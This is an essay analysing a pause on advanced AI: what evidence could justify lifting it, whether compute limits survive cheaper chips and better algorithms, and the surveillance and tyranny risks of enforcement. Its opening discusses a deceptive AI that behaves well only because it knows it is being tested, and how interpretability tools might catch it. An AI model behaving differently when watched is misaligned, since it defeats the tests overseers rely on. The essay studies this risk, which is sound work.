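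Even seven trillion tests could not distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Suppose the judges see an 80% chance that the system is safe and a 20% chance that it is deceptive and would pass every test. However many tests it passes, they should remain at 80%, because both kinds of system would pass. To get from 80% to 99.9%, they need evidence about 250 times as likely to come from a safe system as from a deceptive one.

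Interpretability tools might supply it. A tool would be good enough if it always cleared safe systems and missed only one deceptive system in 250. To check the tool, researchers could train models to deceive and see whether it caught them. By the same formula, they would need about 1,700 catches in a row to be 99.9% sure that it was good enough. Three different tools that each missed one in seven would also be enough, since together they would miss one in 343, but only if their mistakes were independent. They might not be, because a system clever enough to fool one tool might fool them all. The test models would also be weaker than the system the judges had to assess.

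The evidence needed also depends heavily on how safe each judge initially thought the system was. A judge who gave it only a 10% chance of being safe would need evidence about 9,000 times as likely to come from a safe system as from a deceptive one. If every judge must agree, the evidence has to convince the most pessimistic one.

The whole safety argument might also rest on a mistake. If the judges think this has a 1% chance, and that the system would be dangerous in half of those cases, they can't be more than 99.5% confident that the system is safe. A 99.9% standard is therefore nearly as demanding as the strict proof that Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, doubted anyone could supply. A 99% standard is much more achievable. Judges who started at 80% confidence would need a tool that missed no more than one deceptive system in 25, and they could tolerate somewhat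 more doubt about the argument as a whole.

Another option is to lift the pause in steps. The first step would allow a system slightly stronger than existing ones, which would probably be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it were deceptive. Researchers could study it before the next step. The technical body in the MIRI draft could support this approach, since it would already test permitted models to help decide whether the limits should change. However, the risks would add up over many steps. If researchers were 99.9% confident that each of ten steps was safe, they could be only about 99% confident that all ten were. What they learned at one step also might not hold at the next.

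### What a restart needs

This evidence will not appear if the pause also stops the people who could produce it, or leaves them only weak models to study. The MIRI draft therefore lets its technical body authorise safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe, even above the normal limit on training, though either power could veto this. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that safety researchers would need government approval in case their work also made AI more capable, and that this would slow them substantially.

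Less advanced systems can also help. The draft lets people keep using existing models and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. This would keep some engineers in practice, give inspectors experience with real systems, and let the public have some of AI's benefits during the pause.

Expertise is harder to preserve. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. A researcher who is 30 when the halt begins will be 70 after forty years, and the draft forbids teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for monitoring where such researchers work, a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar centre could employ AI researchers on safety, but it would also need permission to train their successors.

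A restart also needs chips and somewhere to use them. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, but rejected it partly because they think inspectors could monitor the chips instead. The stricter plan might delay a country that broke the agreement by a decade or more, but it might also delay a world that had decided it was safe to resume by just as long. Most of what makes a restart possible also makes cheating easier, which is a good reason to keep the riskiest knowledge and equipment in a few monitored places rather than destroy them.

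Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that could lead from today's world to superintelligence. The first four build up the halt in detail, and the fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. They give only one sentence to the sixth, in which the world builds superintelligence. The draft contains one modest way to begin lifting the halt. It divides restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work, which researchers may do under supervision. The technical body may move subjects between the two unless either power vetoes the change. Moving a subject from prohibited to controlled could make it legal to study again years before anyone trained a large model.

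## Whether a worldwide ban can last as computing gets cheaper

A pause can become permanent only if governments can keep enforcing it. Many plans for a worldwide ban would enforce it by limiting compute, because the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two ways to build a "Compute Pause Button". Governments could keep the hardware from unauthorised developers through licences, export controls and control of the supply chain. They could also regulate how the hardware operates, so that large clusters run only with permission.

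A fixed limit on the amount of computation used in training gets weaker with time. Chips become cheaper, so more people can afford a forbidden training run, and developers learn to get the same results from fewer operations, so a run that stays within the limit achieves more.

### Two trends that weaken a compute limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computing a given sum buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the price of computing halves roughly every 2.6 years. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress, which usually includes better training data as well as better methods, reduces the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this number falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would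 have needed about 1,000 two years later.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett imagines an international ban that makes computer hardware 1,000% more expensive to produce, an elevenfold increase. Prices would have to halve about three and a half times to undo that, which would take about seven years if they halved every two years and just over ten if they halved every three. Barnett also cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. Combined with hardware prices that halve every two and a half years, this would halve the cost of training a model to a given level about every seven months and undo the elevenfold increase in two years.

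The two-year figure is quite uncertain. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an 80% interval for the vision estimate that corresponds to a halving time of about five to fifteen months. The two-year figure could therefore be anywhere from just over one year to nearly three. Estimates for language models are similar. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a halving time of about eight months for language models and about a year for AI tasks in general. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between six and eight months.

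Barnett's calculation is less convincing about hardware than about algorithms. It assumes that chips keep improving at their historical pace under a ban strict enough to make them eleven times as expensive. A regime with that much power over chip factories could probably slow the improvement too, but controlling factories would not directly stop anyone from finding a better training method.

### How fast a fixed limit decays

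The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, because many strong models are already public and nobody can recall them. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals for international agreements generally set lower limits than existing legislation does. Scher and colleagues chose theirs partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress, but the buffer is small. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after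 one year.

Newer estimates of the gain are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* through the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models that Meta had trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

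That estimate of *k* comes from only three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, measured the yearly fall in the least compute used to reach each of several capability levels. The weighted average was about sixtyfold and the median sixteenfold. Scher's own guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to two hundredfold.

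The table applies these rates to a model that originally took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It shows how many years pass before developers can match that model within a limit of 10^25 FLOP (just under the scale of GPT-4) and within two of the limits in the MIRI draft.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years to 10^25 | Years to 10^24 | Years to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Estimate from 2024 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
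| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The sixtyfold rate is probably too high. One capability level in the data implied a gain of about 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such erratic results showed the method was unreliable. The commenter added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models do more of their computing in use, which measures of training compute leave out. Scher reran the analysis without two models that the commenter suspected were distorting the result, and the average fell only to 44-fold. The two then made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in a year, with Scher expecting about twentyfold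 and the commenter about thirteenfold.

Even if the higher rates are right, they describe how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody already has. Catching up is easy partly because of distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the compute. But distillation does not let developers reach capabilities that no existing model has. If a ban began before anyone had built advanced AI, there would be no advanced model to copy, and nobody would know which methods worked. The cost of advanced AI would then probably fall more slowly than the rates in the table, from an unknown starting point. A ban that began after one laboratory had succeeded would weaken much faster.

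### How little compute might be enough

The human brain gives a rough idea of how far the cost of advanced AI could fall. Barnett uses Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. This is equivalent to 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds. In 2023 that much computing cost around a million dollars. Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations a second in *Astronomical Waste* would instead give 10^26 FLOP, or about a hundred million dollars at 2023 prices.

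Neither number is a strict lower limit. As Barnett points out, brains did not evolve to be cheap to make in a modern economy, so engineers might eventually do better. They could also do much worse, because an estimate based on one lifetime leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Human intelligence can run on 12 watts in an organ weighing 1.4 kilograms, but people may not be able to discover how to train something similar, especially if the law forbids them to try.

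Still, Carlsmith's median is a problem for the MIRI draft, because the draft's ban on training begins at exactly 10^24 FLOP. The draft would leave clusters unmonitored up to the power of 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could perform 10^24 operations in about two years. Sixteen of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If prices kept halving every 2.6 years, the same computing power would cost about $500 by 2051. Anyone who knew how to train AI as efficiently as the brain learns could then build human-level AI at home by running a cheap computer for two years.

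That would take much better algorithms and a generation of unrestricted progress in chips. A ban could try to prevent both.

### Chips as a point of control

AI chips come from very few companies, so governments have a practical way to limit them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a production process that only two or three of its plants are likely to support. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures for 2025, conclude that inspectors could monitor the supply chain fairly easily and that a secret one would be hard to build. They acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain.

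Their draft would use this concentration to control AI chips. Countries would have 120 days to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would then follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could cap annual production so that no country built up a stockpile. Chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a regime that controlled new supply would soon control most of the useful stock.

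The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods. If those restrictions worked, a $500 computer would never match the half-million-dollar cluster, and Barnett's seven to ten years could become much longer. But some factories use the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips, so it would be difficult to freeze AI chips without slowing progress in smartphone chips. People would have to accept phones and laptops that improved more slowly, or possibly not at all, for as long as the ban lasted.

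The concentration of chipmaking in a few companies might not last either. TSMC and ASML dominate because their work is extremely difficult, but many things that only one company could do fifty years ago are now routine. A thirty-year pause can reasonably rely on the supply chain staying concentrated, but a permanent ban can do so only if governments deliberately keep it that way.

Inspectors would also struggle to find small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needed 10,000 chips at the start of the ban would need fewer than 100 after just over four years. Chip controls can therefore last for a long time only if algorithmic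 progress slows a great deal.

### Whether algorithms would improve without large experiments

Barnett thinks algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as experiments in AI laboratories and ideas that researchers share in papers. If so, this progress could continue under almost any limit on compute. He concludes that stopping it would require an unprecedented police effort against what most people regard as free speech.

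Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI reports experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, which was close to the largest training runs of recent years in their data, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain would come from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations they studied contributed very little.

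These results suggest that a few old ideas, which help more as developers use more compute, account for part of what looks like steady invention. If a ban stopped training runs from getting larger, that part of the progress would stop too, even if nobody restricted research.

None of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, however, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress. Epoch AI's evidence is that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A team with modest hardware might keep improving its data for a long time, although some of the best methods use a stronger model to generate it. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster at larger scales,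 and assumed that it doesn't.

A ban on large runs would also prevent researchers from checking whether their ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look bad at small scale and work at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with a system as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher who had only such systems might have given up on it. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if computing had not become cheaper. Another participant there expects hardware restrictions to fall short eventually.

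A limit of 10^24 FLOP still allows experiments a million times larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues ran, and researchers might find many useful ideas within it. In addition to limiting compute, the MIRI draft therefore prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it restricts monitored training runs to methods on an approved list.

Slowing research would help a great deal even if some of it continued. In the earlier example, the compute needed for a model had to fall fiftyfold to come within the 10^25 limit, which took 3.6 years with a threefold gain each year. If restrictions cut the yearly gain to 10%, it would take 41 years, and at 1% it would take almost four centuries. Nobody knows which rate a real ban could achieve, but the difference between these rates matters far more than whether the gain today is threefold or sixtyfold.

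Averages can also mislead, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that, or a completely different approach to AI that needed far less compute, could undermine a ban with little warning.

Existing AI systems might also do the forbidden research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the systems of the time were not obviously capable enough to make a substantial difference, but this becomes less safe to assume with every new generation of models. They warned that if systems that could automate much of AI research already existed when a ban began, inspectors would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, and use is harder to monitor.

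### Lowering the limits

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit on compute. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this when necessary, and the technical body in the MIRI draft could do the same. That body would know that algorithms were still improving despite the ban if models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP scored higher on its tests from year to year.

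Lowering the limits on compute works well only if progress is slow. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the limit on training would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years to prevent the same capabilities. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all and say it would certainly not be morally desirable to try. They therefore want to restrict research, even though they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

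At a gain of 10% a year, the same reduction from 16 chips to one would take 29 years. Lower limits can make up for the small amount of research that escapes a ban, but they can't replace the ban.

### If the ban leaks

Barnett's argument implies that a permanent ban on advanced AI can last only if governments keep tightening their controls forever. Otherwise, somebody will eventually build advanced AI, and humanity will avoid the stagnation that worries critics of permanent relinquishment.

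A country could easily decide to break a worldwide ban. Barnett compares AI with tax havens, which survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate, even though most governments would like to stop them. A country that developed advanced AI by itself could gain far more than any tax haven. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next country caught up. But other countries would have a much stronger reason to stop a secret superintelligence project, which might kill their citizens, than a tax haven, which only costs them some revenue, and large data centres are harder to hide than money.

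Over a long enough period, even a small yearly chance of failure will probably end a ban. If a secret project has a 2% chance of success each year, the ban has an 87% chance of failing within a century and a 98% chance within two. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, waiting two centuries is trivial compared with never building advanced AI. A ban that secret projects might evade is therefore unlikely to result in permanent relinquishment.

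A secret project to build superintelligence could easily lead to something worse than stagnation. It would have to avoid outside scrutiny, might have little contact with safety researchers, and its staff could feel pressure to finish before inspectors found it. If it built a superintelligence that nobody could control, humanity would go extinct. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Abandoning the agreement would at least let them build it openly, though perhaps in a hurry.

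A violation also has to be large enough to threaten the ban. If advanced AI needed a data centre with 100,000 chips, a thousand illegal clusters of 50 chips might never produce it, unless their owners found a way to train one model across all of them. The MIRI draft prohibits research into that kind of distributed training. A worldwide ban might last for centuries even if people broke it every day, just as laws against smuggling remain in force although people break them.

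### If the ban holds

Controls would have to keep tightening forever only if advanced AI kept getting easier to build forever, which it probably wouldn't. If building advanced AI took at least 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to tighten their limits only until nobody could secretly perform that many operations. If it took at least 10^26, they could stop much sooner. And if they froze both chip technology and algorithms in the first few decades, they might never need controls much stricter than the ones they started with.

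Monitoring would probably get cheaper as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing security features built into chips that could resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Inspectors could then check chips remotely instead of visiting data centres. If every new chip had such features, inspectors could monitor much smaller clusters at little extra cost. This would make a lasting ban more practical, and more worrying to people who fear a permanent one.

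A ban might also become easier to enforce over time, as fewer people know how to build advanced AI. After two or three generations without training in the subject, a group that wanted to build it would have to start from old papers and whatever models had survived. Governments would still have to stay watchful, because these papers and models would give the group an enormous advantage over the first inventors.

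The second half of the dilemma is therefore too strong. A lasting ban needs permanent controls, but they may tighten for only a few decades before levelling off. How oppressive they would be depends largely on where they level off. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would be far less intrusive than checking every home computer, and how far inspections would have to go depends on how much compute advanced AI ultimately requires, which nobody knows.

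A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would be unlikely to become permanent, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would probably make it ineffective within a few years or decades. The most durable ban would also halt progress in chips, restrict research and keep lowering its limits. The MIRI draft does all of this because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until it is safe to end it, but the same measures would help it last long after that.

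## What enforcement and other dangers would do to a world that has stopped

A ban that froze chip technology and restricted research would need someone with the power to enforce it in every country, perhaps for centuries, and whoever held that power could abuse it. The world would still face engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers that have little to do with AI.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

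*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to build one, no government could have kept the method secret for long, and somebody would have used it.

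His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

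Bostrom calls giving up technology in general an "exceedingly unpromising" way to stay safe, because almost all inventive activity would have to stop and the result would itself be permanent stagnation. He supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research, but he thinks protection against dangers nobody can foresee would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

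Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to a computer. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

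Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as an example of a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take a terrible risk. Inspectors at data centres and chip factories could deal with that problem, so an AI ban would need the tags only if people could train advanced AI on ordinary computers.

Even then, threats of punishment would work better than in Bostrom's worst cases. He thinks deterrence fails against people who would destroy a city whatever happened to them. Most people who built AI illegally would probably hope to get rich, and the threat of prison would give them a good reason not to try. But the ban might fail if even one of them succeeded.

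Bostrom also explains why governments might build the surveillance before they need it. A working system would take years to develop, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. The same reasoning could apply to a ban on AI, because a better training method might suddenly bring advanced AI within reach of small groups. A cautious government might therefore install the equipment early and promise to leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. As one safeguard, he suggests a system that operates only when several independent groups agree.

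### Whether the enforcers would become tyrants

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argues that delaying advanced AI for more than a few decades would probably require a world government. A country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, so voluntary cooperation would be unlikely to last. The other countries might have to go to war with any that refused to join. Barnett says he would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that such a catastrophe is imminent.

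Nora Belrose, who also opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, estimated that successfully enforcing a global pause would have a 30–40% chance of leading to tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure to align AI at only 1–2%. On those figures, even a perfectly effective ban would create a much larger risk than it removed. But someone who thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the ban.

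David Manheim asked Belrose whether the enforcement she had in mind was a new international body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. She gave the treaty some chance of being enough but thought that a successful pause would very likely need global government. Differing views on whether a pause needs a world government account for much of the disagreement. Suppose that a world government has a 50% chance of becoming a tyranny and an inspection treaty has a 2% chance. Someone who is about 70% sure that a world government is necessary would then arrive at Belrose's estimate, while someone who is only 10% sure should put the chance of tyranny at about 7%.

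Manheim's main evidence was that the world has largely contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. Only nine states have them today, and experts don't believe any terrorist group or other non-state organisation has ever had one. This is more encouraging for people worried about tyranny than for people who want a permanent ban, because a ban that left nine countries with superintelligence would have failed. The comparison is a little unfair to a ban, though, because the United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals when they began to limit them, while a ban on advanced AI could start before any country had it.

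Chemical weapons are a closer match, because the 1993 convention forbids every member to have them. Inspectors visit chemical plants in many countries, and hardly anyone considers this oppressive. But Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined in 2013. A treaty can survive a violation like that, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if anyone secretly built even one. So the history of arms control shows that inspections can be compatible with freedom, but not that such inspections could keep a ban intact forever.

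Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. He found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom described, and thought that pausing AI would raise the risk of global tyranny only slightly. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, that totalitarian states were hugely influential in the last century, and that modern governments have grown much larger over the past two centuries.

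Stein-Perlman's argument is most convincing if voters face an open choice between the ban and their freedom, but they may never get that choice. Bostrom describes how a society could drift towards total surveillance because each new camera or database was convenient, until complete control needed only "one more turn of the screw". A disaster could also change people's minds quickly. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

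If Stein-Perlman is right, though, the danger of permanent relinquishment is smaller too. A ban can't be permanent if people drop it once cheap computing makes oppression necessary to enforce it. Barnett accepts that his argument shows an indefinite pause to be either impractical or very harmful, and he thinks people should be less keen on one in both cases.

### What critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis add

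*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, argues that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk. States have caused the human disasters that came closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush dissent. If 15% of the population resisted and the government executed them, it would cause the kind of devastation it was meant to prevent.

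The essay also argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Strict monitoring of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. Faster progress would bring the antidotes sooner and shorten the time humanity is vulnerable.

The essay uses an urn with only two balls to show what humanity loses by stagnating. One ball destroys civilisation, and the other protects against the first. Drawing both gives an even chance of extinction or lasting safety, depending on which comes out first. If humanity draws neither, it stays on Earth until nature destroys it. If that takes a billion years and a century is worth the same in either world, the gamble has the higher expected value when a safe civilisation would last more than two billion years.

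This depends on the antidote arriving in time, and on safety being permanent once it does. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no time to invent a defence, so hurrying towards AI is riskier than hurrying towards vaccines. But the essay is right that if biology kept advancing while AI did not, people might learn to make new diseases before they could design treatments quickly enough. Whether advanced AI would help attackers or defenders more is hard to predict.

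Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that oppression would create more of the people surveillance was meant to catch. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. A fictional example isn't evidence of how common such people would be, but Bostrom's worst cases require only one. Ćirković therefore wants governments to treat limiting totalitarianism as part of protecting civilisation.

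He also thinks that researchers should map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance. Governments could then block those technologies without watching everything that everyone does. A ban on advanced AI is targeted in this way, so its supporters don't have to accept Bostrom's broader case for surveillance. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Even if he is right, an AI ban would need just as much enforcement.

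### Whether a tyranny could last without advanced AI

Tyrannies have tended to fall eventually. Dictators die, their successors want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make lock-in feasible, meaning that a regime or a set of values could last for an extremely long time. Software doesn't age and can be copied exactly, so a regime with AI officials could keep their goals the same from one generation to the next. AI could also replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise rebel. A regime that prevented anyone from building advanced AI would give up its best chance of lasting for millions of years.

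If this is right, a tyranny without advanced AI would probably decay, and the ban might well fall with it, so critics of a ban can't simply add the danger of eternal tyranny to the danger of eternal stagnation. The tyranny could still do terrible harm before it fell. Barnett also fears that distrust and corruption would outlast the ban, in which case a badly damaged society would build advanced AI.

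The case for lock-in is uncertain. Holden Karnofsky has also argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists this among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". If even advanced AI couldn't keep a regime in power for that long, a regime without it would be even less likely to last.

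But governments don't need advanced AI for surveillance. Software that recognises suspicious behaviour on video is far less capable than a machine that can do nearly all human intellectual work, and a ban on advanced AI might leave it legal. Earlier rebels could often organise because the police didn't know what they were doing, which such software could make less likely. A halted world might therefore be harder to liberate than past dictatorships, although human officers would still have to make the arrests and could still change sides.

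The people who enforced the ban would also be in the best position to break it. Bostrom suggests that a global authority that had abolished national nuclear weapons could keep an arsenal in case someone tried to build more. An authority that had banned advanced AI could make the same case for keeping a few large data centres. If its leaders secretly used them to build superintelligence, they might control both the inspectors and the only advanced AI in the world, and the tyranny might continue after relinquishment had ended.

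### Danger that adds up over time

Even a free and well-governed world could not halt safely for long if its other dangers stayed high. Ord separates state risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, from transition risks, which humanity faces once, while going through a change. Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as countries have nuclear weapons, while building the first superintelligence is a transition risk. In an interview with Ord, Andy Fitch inferred that we should deal with state risks as fast as possible but take transitions at a pace we can sustain. A halt postpones the transition to advanced AI, but the state risks continue in the meantime.

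If the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is *r*, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so even a small yearly risk becomes a very large cumulative risk over the periods that matter here.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

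In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord argued that natural risks must be low because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk should be below about one in 1,000 per century, or roughly one in 100,000 a year. If the natural risk is close to that limit, a halted world with a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years would have to be almost as safe as the world was before humans had dangerous technology.

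We are probably nowhere near that. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives Ord's estimate of the total risk this century as one in six, which includes one in ten for AI. In *The Precipice* he puts engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers at one in thirty each, and other human-made dangers at one in fifty. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are each about one in a thousand, and natural dangers add very little. If these are independent, the dangers other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year, which is very close to the first row of the table.

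The match is partly luck. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. The halted world would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if the true risk were ten times lower, but only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred if the risk were ten times higher. Some of the dangers on Ord's list might also be less likely if nobody had advanced AI to help cause them.

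At a risk of 0.1% a year, waiting about 105 years is as dangerous as taking Ord's one-in-ten risk from AI. A government might still be right to wait longer, because the delay could make AI much safer. But a world that waited for centuries and then built advanced AI would have run both the risk of waiting and the risk from AI.

Even without a disaster, every year in a halted world could bring suffering and deaths from old age that better technology could have prevented. Bostrom calls this possibility the "bleeding world hypothesis".

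### Whether a halted world could make itself safer

Humanity's chances are much better if the yearly risk falls. Suppose it begins at 0.1% and halves every hundred years. The total risk over all time is then limited, and humanity has about an 87% chance of never suffering a catastrophe (ignoring natural dangers, which wouldn't keep falling at that rate by themselves). If the risk halves only every thousand years, the chance drops to 24%. A permanent halt could therefore be fairly safe if people reduced the other dangers within a few centuries.

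These dangers may not fall. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thinks that in the few years since his book came out, the risk from climate change has decreased, while the risk of nuclear war has increased because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The COVID-19 pandemic led to better vaccines, but it also exposed how badly prepared the world's institutions were.

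Better institutions could reduce some of these dangers without new technology. For example, governments already know how to dismantle nuclear warheads. But Bostrom points out that they have managed only limited disarmament after decades of trying, even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that the threat was real. Protection against engineered diseases probably needs new science as well as better institutions.

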